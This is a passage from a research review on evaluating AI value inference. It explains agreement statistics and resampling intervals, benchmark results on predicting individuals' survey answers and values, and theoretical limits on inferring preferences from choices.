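To calculate the intervals, the researchers drew 25 participants at random from the original 25, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. They kept each person's answers together, recalculated the agreement, and repeated this 100,000 times. The last column shows the range of the middle 95 percent of the results. The column before it shows what the usual formula would give.

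| Questions | Agreement | 95% interval if answers were independent | 95% interval from resampling people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 114 of 125 (91.2%) | 86.2–96.2% | 83.2–97.6% |
| Close | 78 of 125 (62.4%) | 53.9–70.9% | 48.8–76.0% |
| All | 192 of 250 (76.8%) | 71.6–82.0% | 68.0–85.2% |

On the close questions, the usual formula suggests that people sided with the models more often than not. But resampling people gives an interval that includes 50 percent, so they may have been evenly split.

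For all ten questions together, the correct interval is about 1.6 times as wide as the usual one, so the 250 answers were worth only about 93 independent ones. A standard approximation shows how this depends on the design:

effective number of answers = total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of answers per person and r is the correlation between answers from the same person. In this study r comes to about 0.19. Asking the same 25 people 100 questions each would raise the effective number from 93 to only about 127. Asking 250 people ten questions each would raise it to about 930, for the same total of 2,500 answers. A researcher who can afford more comparisons should usually spend them on more people.

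The ten questions stayed the same throughout, so these intervals reflect only how other people might answer those same questions. A study that draws its pairs of values at random and generalises beyond them also needs to allow for variation between pairs.

The problem is harder in the Dutch study because it had only two evaluators, and resampling two people reveals almost nothing about how a third would have judged. Researchers could instead resample the residents, keeping the comparisons about each resident together. This would be better than treating the 122 agreed pairs as independent, but the result would still apply only to these two evaluators.

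### Averages that hide the individual

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, most participants agreed with the models on each of the ten questions, so agreement measured by majorities was 100 percent. Measured by individual answers, it was 77 percent, and on the closest question only 14 of the 25 participants agreed with the models. Majorities are a reasonable way to study what a group thinks, but a values check concerns one person at a time.

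Matching a group's overall split proves even less. Suppose 60 out of 100 people put freedom above safety, and the AI also predicts "freedom" for 60 of the 100. These may not be the same 60 people, so the AI could be right about as few as 20 of the 100 or as many as all of them. Assigning the same predictions at random would get about 52 right.

An average over individuals is better, but it can still hide people whom the AI gets badly wrong. An AI that matches 80 percent of answers on average across 20 people might score close to 80 percent for everyone, or it might score 93 percent for 15 people and 41 percent for the other 5, which is worse than random guessing. Publishing each person's score, or at least the lowest few, shows which is the case.

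Some measures also miss errors that affect everyone in the same way. Yun and colleagues found that their AI tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. If an AI adds a point to everyone's score for self-direction, the correlation across people doesn't change, because the differences between people stay the same. But self-direction may move up in each person's ranking, and a researcher who compares rankings within each person will see that error.

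### Can the AI replace a human judge?

None of these measures shows how much agreement is enough for an AI to replace an outside evaluator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror designed the alternative annotator test for this decision. It needs at least three human judges and usually 50 to 100 items.

The researcher leaves out one evaluator at a time and checks whether the AI or that evaluator agrees better with the rest. Suppose three evaluators have each made the same 100 comparisons. With the first evaluator left out, the AI agrees better with the other two on 20 comparisons, the first evaluator agrees better on 15, and the AI and the first evaluator tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the AI does at least as well as the evaluator on 85 percent of comparisons, and the evaluator does at least as well as the AI on 80 percent.

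The AI beats this evaluator if a statistical test supports the claim that

AI's share > evaluator's share − ε.

The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper and quicker the AI is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 if the evaluators are online workers, 0.15 if they have some training and 0.2 if they are experts. The researcher repeats the comparison for each evaluator and corrects for multiple tests. The AI passes if it beats at least half of the evaluators.

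The result depends heavily on ε. In the example, the AI clearly wins with an allowance of 0.1 (p ≈ 0.007), but without an allowance, its lead of five percentage points could easily be luck (p = 0.2). Calderon and colleagues tried different values of ε with four language models on ten datasets. Nearly every model passed nearly every test when ε was above 0.3, and nearly all of them failed when it was below 0.05. Researchers should therefore choose ε before they see the results. The test also shares a weakness with raw agreement, in that someone who gave every summary a 5 would pass because most of the comparisons would be ties. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rarer answers.

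For a values check, the bigger problem is whose judgements the AI has to match. Calderon and colleagues prove that an AI that always gives the judges' majority answer gets a perfect score. If the judges are outside evaluators, passing shows that the AI can do their job, but it may also repeat any mistakes they share about the person.

A variant of the test avoids this problem. Calderon and colleagues devised it for cases with only one trusted expert, and it compares how well the AI and non-experts match that expert's answers. When the question is what someone values, that person can serve as the expert. A researcher could ask a friend, a colleague and a stranger to predict the person's answers, and test whether the AI predicts them better than each of the three. A finding that the AI predicts the answers as well as a friend does is easier to interpret than a kappa of 0.4.

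The original test needs the same judges to answer many of the same items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human answers for each item, whoever gave them, and calculates alpha. It then replaces one of the three with the AI's answer and calculates alpha again, and repeats this over many resampled sets of items. The AI passes if the researcher can be confident that it raises disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than a tenth of its original value. For example, if the human answers have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha must stay above 0.56 after the replacement.

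The new test seems to pick out the right models where researchers can check. On a set of photographs with known correct labels, nine combinations of a model and a prompting method were at least as accurate as the average person. Eight of those nine passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Across 20 datasets, models given a standard prompt passed in 71 of 201 cases, and the outcome depended mainly on the task. Passing the test on the tone of restaurant reviews is therefore no evidence that a model can judge values.

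The allowance grows as the human judges disagree more, and in simulations even random answers sometimes passed the test when human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. This threshold is better justified than the label "fair" because it is based on how the test behaves. The Dutch evaluators' alpha was at most about 0.18, which is below the threshold, and the test needs three answers per item anyway.

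A model can also pass overall but fail for some groups. In a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the human judges. When they tested 13 demographic groups separately, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx judges.

### Which measure for which design?

| Design | Measure | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
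| One judge picks between two items | Share of matching answers, next to the score of a group-average prediction | How often the AI is right, and how much of that comes from knowing what most people prefer |
| Two judges choose from the same set of answers | Kappa, with how often each judge used each answer | Agreement beyond chance |
| Ratings on a scale, or comparisons with ties | Weighted kappa | Agreement beyond chance, with small misses counting less |
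| Several judges, some answers missing | Krippendorff's alpha | How consistent the judges are as a group |
| Two complete rankings | Kendall's tau, with how often the top values match | How similar the two orders are |
| Rankings with many ties | Kemeny distance, with contradictions and ties reported separately | Whether the rankings conflict or one of them says little |
| Many answers from each judge | Any of the above, with intervals from resampling judges | How much the result might change with other people |
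| AI to replace an outside evaluator | Alternative annotator test, or AltRA-Test if different judges saw different items | Whether the AI fits in with the other evaluators |
| AI against people who know the person concerned | Single-expert version of the alternative annotator test | Whether the AI predicts the person's answers as well as they do |

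## How accurately do current AI systems infer an individual's values?

Most large tests of value inference use a survey that people have already answered. The tests show the AI some of a person's answers and have it predict the rest. The person's own held-out answers serve as the judgements, so researchers don't have to recruit judges and can test an AI on hundreds of people cheaply. But few survey questions are about which of two values matters more to a person, so these tests measure how well an AI predicts opinions that reflect the person's values, and only indirectly whether it has their priorities in the right order.

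Scores on these tests mean little without baselines. The simplest are choosing at random and always predicting the majority answer, which can often be right without distinguishing one person from another. A stricter baseline gives the AI only demographic facts, such as age, education and country. If the AI predicts no better after reading 200 of the person's answers, it has probably recognised a type of person rather than an individual. Running the AI with no personal information also shows how well it can predict answers from a general sense of what people say.

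The difficulty of the test also depends on which questions are hidden. An AI can easily predict whether someone trusts strangers if it has seen that they trust their neighbours. Hiding every question on a topic makes the test harder and a better measure of whether the AI has understood the person.

### IndieValueCatalog

The World Values Survey asks people around the world about topics such as family, religion, trust and politics. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) turned 253 of its questions into statements that a person might make, to create IndieValueCatalog, which covers 93,279 people. The statements come in a detailed version, with an average of 3.7 options per question, and a broad version, with an average of 2.2. For example, a life satisfaction rating of 7 out of 10 becomes "somewhat satisfied"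 in the detailed version and "satisfied" in the broad one.

Each model read 50 to 200 of a person's statements, then chose the most likely statement for each of 39 other questions from 13 topics. The researchers tested the models on 800 people and repeated the test with three different sets of hidden questions.

| Method | Broad statements | Detailed statements |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
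| Majority answer across the survey | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o, no personal information | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Majority answer among the most similar people | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the survey | **74.7%** | **60.6%** |

The statements raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the broad version by almost nine points, but predicting the majority answer for everyone would still have been more accurate. On the detailed version, GPT-4o predicted people's answers better from their demographics than from 200 of their statements, and its accuracy was 13 points below that of the majority answer. This comparison slightly favours the majority answer, which came from the survey itself, whereas GPT-4o had to estimate how most people answer each question.

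The last two rows show that the statements contained much more information than GPT-4o used. A method that uses no language model, and simply takes the majority answer of the survey respondents whose answers most resemble this person's, beat GPT-4o by ten points on the broad version and 24 on the detailed one. The trained Llama model did slightly better still, although it is small and had scored only 54.3 percent on the broad version before training. Similarly, in the kidney experiments, a simple decision tree predicted people's choices better than language models did.

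### Hiding a whole topic

These results are dated, since GPT-4o is from 2024. *ExpertIVS*, by Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), tested the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash on 480 people from 12 countries in the same survey. The model had to predict all of a person's answers on one topic from their demographics and their answers on the other 12. It was right 52.1 percent of the time when given this information as statements in the style of IndieValueCatalog. Accuracy rose to 57.4 percent when the researchers replaced the statements with the model's own summaries of each part of the survey, written as a sociologist might write them.

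Gemini's lower scores don't show that it is a worse model than GPT-4o, which scored 63.5 percent, because the two were tested differently. Gemini had no answers on the hidden topic to work from, and the researchers counted a prediction as correct if it fell within the same range of the scale as the person's answer, while Jiang and colleagues used a different rule. It is also hard to say whether 57.4 percent is good without a majority-answer baseline scored the same way.

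The abstract of *ExpertIVS* gives more prominence to another figure, 90.8 percent, which is the model's accuracy on questions that its summaries already covered. This shows that the summaries preserved most of what people had said, but the model had nothing to infer. Removing the demographic facts lowered accuracy on these questions by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.6 points when the topic was hidden.

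*ValueSim* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gave four models about 232 of each person's 290 answers to the survey and had them predict the rest, for 100 people. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with an average error about half that of guessing (0.257 against 0.507). It first turned the answers into a life story, then considered each question from a cognitive, an emotional and a behavioural angle. When it only read the list of answers, its error was 0.355.

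### Does it help to write a profile first?

A written profile is useful for a values check because the person it describes can read it and object. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of a person's ratings and describe the values behind them. To test how much the profile left out, a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, used either the profile or the original ratings to predict the person's ratings of other items. The items included political opinions, moral judgements and text that might be toxic or hateful.

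The researchers measured how much each source reduced the model's prediction error, using a measure called log loss that penalises confident mistakes most heavily:

share preserved = (loss with no information − loss with profile) / (loss with no information − loss with ratings).

If the original ratings cut the loss from 1.00 to 0.80 and the profile cut it to 0.86, the profile preserved 0.14/0.20, or 70 percent, of the ratings' improvement. The real profiles preserved more than 70 percent on all four large datasets. This percentage is a share of the ratings' improvement, which may itself be modest, so it doesn't mean 70 percent accuracy.

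Profiles were also more useful than demographics on every dataset that had both, except the survey of American political opinions, where knowing someone's party helps a lot in predicting their answers. On that survey and one about toxic chatbot conversations, dividing people into eight groups and giving each group a shared profile worked about as well as giving each person their own. So an AI can predict people's answers on some subjects quite well without knowing much that is unique to them.

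Other studies disagree about whether profiles help or hurt. Du and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found that summaries beat plain lists of answers. But Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, found that replacing a person's answers with a summary lowered accuracy for all three of their models, by up to 9.8 points, when they used all the available data. In one of their examples, a woman said that getting annoyed when people take her attention away did "not apply at all" to her, the lowest of six points on the scale. The summary said only that she does not react annoyed, so a later reader couldn't tell how strongly she had answered.

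These studies use summaries of different lengths and for different purposes, and different models to read them, so there may be no general answer. A researcher who wants a readable profile can test it against the original answers, as Sorensen and colleagues did, to see how much accuracy it loses.

### Digital twins

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that is given a large amount of data about one real person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, by Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), is the toughest test so far. The researchers had answers to more than 500 questions from a large group of Americans. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, politics and hiring by algorithm, and compared each person's answers with those of their twin, which ran on GPT-4.1.

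The twins' accuracy score includes partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 earns 83 percent. Random answers scored 62.9 percent under this rule, so the twins' 74.8 percent is only 11.9 points better than chance. The next table shows how much of such scores comes from information about the individual.

| Study and model | No personal information | Demographics only | The person's answers |
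|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o, broad statements | 54.8% | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Peng and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann, Qwen 3 | 65–66% | 70.6% | 76.2% |

The studies used different questions and scoring rules, so scores can only be compared within a row. Hundreds of personal answers raised GPT-4o's score by about three points over demographics alone, and Qwen 3's by almost six. GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

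The twins did gain a little more from the full data than this suggests. Peng and colleagues also measured, for each question, whether people with higher scores had twins with higher scores. This correlation averaged 0.20 with the full data and 0.15 with demographics alone. An error that shifts everyone's answers by the same amount doesn't lower the correlation, so it can improve while accuracy stays the same. It also doesn't show whether any one person puts privacy above safety.

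Kinzinger and Hartmann report much higher correlations, up to 0.59 for Qwen 3. They used a long-running German household survey, with 500 people and 183 hidden questions, and suggest that the correlations are higher because it contains more information about individuals than the American data. The subject matter probably also contributed, since only about seven of the hidden questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. Many of the others were about work, housing, migration or income, where one fact often implies another. Their highest accuracy, 78.8 percent with Gemma 4, is therefore weak evidence that a model of that size can infer values.

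### Would a stronger model do better?

No published held-out test of values appears to have used the strongest models of late 2026. The closest is the revised study by Park and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 5.5 predicted 72.8 percent of people's answers to a general social survey. Yun and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict answers to a values questionnaire from people's chats, but their study included only 20 people.

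A stronger model may not be enough. Peng and colleagues repeated their test with several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and got the best overall results from the older GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, but the correlation was still only 0.23. In 154 of the 164 outcomes they measured, the twins' answers varied less than the people's did, as if each twin's answers had been pulled towards the model's usual one. Another possible remedy is to train a model on how people's answers go together, as Jiang and colleagues did with a small model, instead of relying on its existing assumptions about people. An obvious next experiment would be to train a current model this way.

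### Reading values in posts and conversations

Some studies test a narrower skill, recognising the values in a text. Epstein and colleagues asked annotators to rate how strongly social media posts expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values, from 0 to 6. They collected 32,370 sets of ratings, 30 from each person, and the annotators often disagreed about the values in a post. The researchers then compared one person's ranking of the 19 values with other rankings for the same post.

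| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| Average of all the other people who rated the post | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that people agreed about | 0.294 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

The researchers adjusted the model to each person using their answers to 25 extra questions, which were chosen because an earlier group had disagreed about them. The final model agreed with people 66 percent better than people agreed with one another. But about three quarters of the improvement over the original GPT-4o came from training it on the consensus, and the rest came from the adjustment.

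All the correlations are low partly because most posts express few values. If two people each see one faint value in a post but pick different ones, their correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. If both see none, the correlation is undefined, so the researchers had to leave the case out. The order of the rows is more reliable than the exact correlations.

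The study concerns what people see in other people's posts, so it doesn't show that the model can infer what anyone values. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly people held the value helped predict how readily they saw it in a post. This is a problem for checks that rely on outside evaluators, who may read their own values into the evidence.

*Values in the Wild*, by Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic, reports a far higher figure. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet list the values in 308,210 conversations between users and Claude. To check the method, six reviewers looked at its output on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. The reviewers approved 98.8 percent of the results for values Claude had expressed and 93.8 percent (75 of 80) for values users had expressed.

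Huang and colleagues' reviewers had an easier job than Epstein and colleagues' participants, who rated every post without seeing a model's answer. The reviewers considered which values they would have listed, then checked that the model's list covered these and that its reasoning made sense. People will often accept a sensible list that they would not have written. Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not measure how often the reviewers agreed.

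The labels for users were also deliberately limited to values they stated. If someone planning a family reunion says they want it to strengthen family bonds, the model should list family bonds. It should not infer from a question about a cheap campground that they care about including poorer relatives. The model found no stated values in 54.9 percent of the conversations. The check therefore supports the claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet can usually identify the values people state in a conversation, but it doesn't cover unstated values or how a person ranks their values.

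The inferred values also depend on the model. Koo and colleagues had 12 models rate ten values in 245 conversations, and two models' ratings of the same value differed by an average of 0.84 on a scale from 1 to 5. A difference that large can reverse the order of two values that a person ranks close together.

### Which values and which people do AI systems get most wrong?

In each of the World Values Survey tests, models predicted economic values poorly. In *ExpertIVS*, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly predicted 46.3 percent of these answers, compared with 71.2 percent for security and 69.4 percent for happiness and well-being. GPT-4o and the other models in Jiang and colleagues' study were also less accurate on economic values than on most others. In *ValueSim*, DeepSeek-V3 improved on guessing by about a third on questions about economic integrity, compared with two thirds on questions about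 happiness.

Some of this difficulty has little to do with inferring values. Even when the summaries already covered a person's economic answers, Gemini got only 78.5 percent of them right, its lowest score on any topic. The summaries had probably left out people's exact positions on the scale. People also disagree more about economics than about topics such as ethical norms, and Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell as disagreement rose (correlation of −0.58).

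Gemini's lowest score on a hidden topic was 42.2 percent, for the postmaterialist index. These questions ask people to pick the most important of several national goals, such as keeping order or protecting free speech. With four goals to choose from, guessing would be right about a quarter of the time, so the score is above chance. Still, of all the survey's questions, these come closest to asking which value a person puts first.

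There is less evidence about Schwartz's values. In the social media study, the trained GPT-4o and individual people were both furthest from the consensus on caring and humility. GPT-4o was closest on personal security, where it was barely more accurate than a typical person. Yun and colleagues' AI, by contrast, had its highest weighted kappa on humility, so a value that is hard to see in a stranger's post may be easier to infer from a month of chat. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) describes a dataset that could support a larger test. It contains people's answers to 21 items from the Schwartz Value Survey, their answers on behalf of most people in their culture, and a statement of their values in their own words. A researcher could give an AI the written statement and test whether its predictions match the person's own answers better than the answers they gave for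 their culture.

Accuracy varies widely between countries, but the differences depend on the method. With the sociological summaries, Gemini was right 67.8 percent of the time for people in Britain and 49.3 percent for people in Kenya. With the simpler statements, it was most accurate for Egypt, at 58.2 percent, compared with 54.1 percent for Britain. The summaries raised accuracy by 13.7 percentage points for Britain and 0.1 for Egypt, so much of Britain's lead came from how the researchers presented the data. Each country's figure is based on only 40 people.

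Two models with the same average accuracy can also differ in how much their accuracy varies between groups of people. An early version of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B both scored 63.7 percent on IndieValueCatalog. When Jiang and colleagues divided people by 13 characteristics, such as income, the standard deviation in accuracy between groups averaged 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama. Training the smaller Llama model on the survey helped most where it had been least accurate, adding 18 points in South America and 13 in Oceania. The people from Oceania all lived in New Zealand and gave unusually similar answers, which made them easier to predict.

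Within the United States, Peng and colleagues' twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. The models may know less about these people, but some of the gap may come from people changing their own answers. In Park and colleagues' study, the least educated and poorest participants did this most. Peng and colleagues' accuracy figures aren't adjusted for these changes, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap comes from the AI's errors.

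## What can high agreement fail to show?

A future AI that did far better than these models, matching 95 percent of someone's held-out answers, could still be wrong about their values. It might have mistaken the person's bad habits for what they want, or picked up on a superficial feature that happened to go along with a value. The questions might have dealt with one case at a time, while the person cares about the overall pattern. Or the AI might have matched what the person says about themselves, while their choices suggest different values. More questions of the same kind would not reveal any of these errors.

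### Values or mistakes?

Suppose a lawyer has ten chances to go home for dinner with her family and stays at the office eight times. She may put achievement above family and usually act on that priority, or she may put family first and usually give in to pressure from her boss. Both explanations predict that she will stay late about 80 percent of the time, so an AI that picks the wrong one will match her held-out choices as well as an AI that picks the right one.

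The AI infers that she prefers working late only because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that people usually choose what they value more. If working late has utility u for her and going home has utility v, an 80 percent chance of staying requires u − v to be about 1.4 under this model. If the two utilities were swapped and she tended to choose the option she values less, the chance of staying would still be 80 percent.

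Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores how good each action is for that person in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's reasoning, biases and lapses:

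p(R) = behaviour.

An observer sees only a person's behaviour, which is compatible with any reward function because some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. One such planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even for an AI that knows what they would do in every situation. Whatever the AI does on the person's behalf, some reward function it can't rule out would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

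The paper's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and three absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. The lawyer might want nothing at all and just behave this way, want exactly what she does at every moment, or want the opposite of everything she does and always get it wrong. A realistic account would have to specify each of her biases and its strength, so it is probably much longer, although this is a conjecture. They prove that, in any reasonable programming language, every sensible explanation has a counterpart of about the same length in which her wants and her planning are both reversed.

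Their example is a poker game. Alice has a strong hand and must call or fold. Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. These motives are opposites, but both lead her to call. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, contrasts such cases with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful. An AI meant to help Alice would need to know which motive she had.

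Knowing how Alice reached her decision would help. She was playing for money if she estimated her chances from the cards and called because her chances were good, but not if she estimated them from Bob's manner and called because they were poor. Watching her play with Bob's cards face up would also help, but only if we assume she understands the cards in front of her.

In practice, everyone who infers values makes such assumptions. People judge one another's motives every day and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann say is possible only because they share some beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. Some are modest enough to use in a values check, such as the assumptions that people choose better when they are calm and informed than when they are under pressure, and that regret is a sign of a mistake.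 If the lawyer says that family matters more to her and regrets most of her late evenings, she has probably been giving in to pressure. Researchers can also build a specific error, such as short-sighted planning, into their model and estimate it together with the preferences.

A sceptic could reply that the lawyer misjudges herself, as people sometimes do. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of the questions affected how people assessed their own values. The theorem means that matching someone's choices can't justify the assumptions used to interpret those choices. Value inference may still work, but a researcher has to state those assumptions and defend them separately.

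### A value or something that comes with it?

A patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, even when the wait for an appointment is longer. These doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An AI might learn that the patient values having a say in their treatment, or only that they like family doctors. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test that distinguishes the two.

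The test describes imaginary users who choose between AI assistants. In the examples shown to a model, a value always comes with a superficial preference. One user, for instance, always picks a legal assistant that avoids harm and sends frequent updates over one that corrects past errors and sends few. The final question swaps the updates, so this user must choose between an assistant that avoids harm but sends few updates and one that corrects errors and sends many. A model should predict the first choice if it has learned the value and the second if it has learned the superficial preference.

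The values were six moral duties adapted from the philosopher W. D. Ross and five of Schwartz's values. The 20 superficial preferences included formal or informal address. Nine models made about 105,000 predictions in total. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers told the models to go by the user's underlying values if these conflicted with superficial preferences.

| Model | Followed the value | Followed the value when told to |
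|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 27% |
| **All nine** | **30%** | **33%** |

Every model followed the superficial preference more often than the value. Showing the models 40 examples made no real difference, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the overall rate of following the value to 25 percent, apparently because the reasoning kept returning to the superficial features. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may do better.

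Ashkinaze and colleagues also report two high human scores. In one check, the researchers told people which value a user preferred and asked them to predict the user's choice, and 91 percent of the predictions favoured the option with that value. In the other, they told people which value and superficial preference each option was supposed to express, and people matched the descriptions to the options with 98 percent accuracy. Models scored 95 and 99 percent on the same two checks. These scores show that the options were clearly written. In the task where the models scored 30 percent, however, they had to work out the values from examples. Nobody measured how well people do on that task, so the gap between 30 and 91 percent does not show that people do better than models.

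A score of 30 percent may also not be a failure. The examples fit the value and the superficial preference equally well, and the users are imaginary, so nobody can be asked which explanation is right. Someone who has picked frequent updates 40 times in a row may simply like frequent updates. The superficial preference was probably easier to spot, because the instructions for writing the options banned the name of the value but not the name of the preference. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the option with the value isn't always reasonable. The second column of results is more worrying, because those instructions told the models to put values first and the models still mostly didn't.

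Ordinary held-out accuracy could easily fail to reveal this problem. If the value and the superficial feature point to the same option in every held-out choice, an AI that has learned only the feature will get every choice right. Suppose instead that they point to the same option in 90 percent of the patient's held-out choices. An AI that looks only at the doctor's specialty will get only those right and score 90 percent. An AI that follows the value in 30 percent of the remaining choices, like the average model here, will score 93 percent. A researcher might attribute the seven-point shortfall to the patient's inconsistency.

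Ashkinaze and colleagues describe their design as a worst case. In real life, values and superficial features seldom coincide perfectly, and a month of messages will usually contain some exceptions that an AI can learn from. We can't tell from the benchmark how often an AI mistakes a superficial feature for a value in real people, but it can do so with little effect on an ordinary accuracy score.

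### When the pattern matters

Some couples want to visit each set of parents in alternate years at Christmas. If someone asks which parents they prefer to visit, without saying where they went last year, neither answer expresses what they want. Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities of this kind cannot be detected from pairwise comparisons.

In their example, two goods can each go to a relative or a stranger. The person cares almost entirely about equal shares and slightly about family. The table gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family 0.1.

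| Outcome | Equality | Family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative gets both | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One each | 1 | 0.5 | **0.95** |
| Stranger gets both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now a researcher asks who should get the first good and says nothing about the second. Equality favours the relative by a full point if the second good is going to the stranger, and the stranger by a full point if it is going to the relative. The person doesn't know which, so these two effects cancel out. Family favours the relative by half a point either way, so it decides the answer despite its small weight. The same happens when the researcher asks only about the second good.

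An AI that learns from these answers will infer that only family matters and give both goods to the relative. This outcome scores 0.10 by the person's own weights, when 0.95 was possible. The AI's choice gets closer to the worst one available as the person cares less about family.

The AI's mistaken account still fits the answers perfectly. With a weight of 0.1, family gives the relative an advantage of only 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. The model multiplies this advantage by a number representing how precisely the person answers. If that number is 10, the result is 0.5, and the person picks the relative 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 62 percent, of the time. For someone who cares only about family, the relative's advantage is 0.5. If that person answers less precisely, with a multiplier of 1, they also pick the relative 62 percent of the time. The AI therefore cannot distinguish an egalitarian with a slight family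 bias from a less consistent person who cares only about family.

Flanigan and Si's theorem holds for any number of such priorities and any number of comparisons. The true weight on equality could be anything from zero to just below one, and the answers would look the same. A more intelligent AI could not do better with the same comparisons. Held-out comparisons would not expose the error either, because they have the same gap.

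The proof assumes that the person gives equal weight to every way the other cases might turn out, and that the arguments on the two sides balance exactly. It also assumes that the person adds up the support from different priorities, or combines it in some similar way, and always picks a side. Real people may not answer like this. Someone who assumes that the relative will get the second good anyway would lean towards the stranger for the first, and the AI would then have some evidence that the person cares about equality.

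The problem remains when the person wants the relative to get slightly more than half, a case Flanigan and Si also consider. Suppose the targets are 55 percent for the relative and 45 percent for the stranger, and the loss is the sum of the squared distances from those targets. If the other good is going to the stranger, giving this one to the relative reduces the loss by 0.60. If the other is going to the relative, giving this one to the stranger reduces it by 0.40. Choosing the relative therefore reduces the loss more on average, so the person leans towards the relative both times. These answers do contain evidence of the priority, but an AI that treats each case separately will misread it and give the relative everything, although the person wanted a nearly even split.

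Flanigan and Si propose asking people for their priorities directly. The AI would first ask the person to describe in words how decisions should and shouldn't work. It would then ask comparison questions and the reasons for the answers, add any new priorities that came up, and reinterpret the earlier answers using the longer list. They acknowledge that translating a phrase such as "nobody should be left out" into a formula could go wrong, and they have not yet tried the procedure with people. Even with a perfectly balanced priority on its list, the AI can't work out that priority's weight from comparisons of single cases and would need to ask about the whole pattern.

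The kidney studies asked about one pair of patients at a time, so a participant who wanted kidneys to go equally often to rich and poor patients over the years had no way to show it. As Flanigan and Si note, this problem didn't arise in the Dutch energy consultation, because residents divided points among whole policies.

### What people say and what they choose

The values an AI infers for someone may match their questionnaire answers closely and their choices poorly, or the other way round. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, collected both kinds of evidence from the same people. They recruited 55 Americans and kept the 47 who passed enough attention checks. Participants filled in a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, then said what they would do in about 107 everyday situations taken from Reddit.

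In one situation, a separated parent learns that their three-year-old son will spend the day at the house of his father's new partner, although the parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. The parent can insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting about the agreement, focus on the boy's enjoyment of the day, or remind the father of the family's traditions. Each option represents a different value from Schwartz's original ten. Two language models wrote the options, and two experts who were asked to find the option for a given value were right 91 percent of the time.

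The questionnaire and the choices had a correlation of only 0.41, which Huang and colleagues call a "knowledge-action gap". They averaged everyone's questionnaire score for each of the ten values, averaged how often people chose each value in the situations, and correlated the two sets of averages, so the figure doesn't describe individuals. A correlation based on ten points is also very imprecise. If the ten values were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.30 to 0.83.

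The options may also explain much of the gap. If the kind option is usually the most sensible advice, people will choose it often whatever their priorities. The participants' average choices correlated at 0.99 with those of ten language models, although the participants differed widely from one another. This suggests that some options appealed to nearly everyone. A better test would be whether people who score high on tradition choose the traditional option more often than other people do. Huang and colleagues have published their raw results, so somebody could calculate this.

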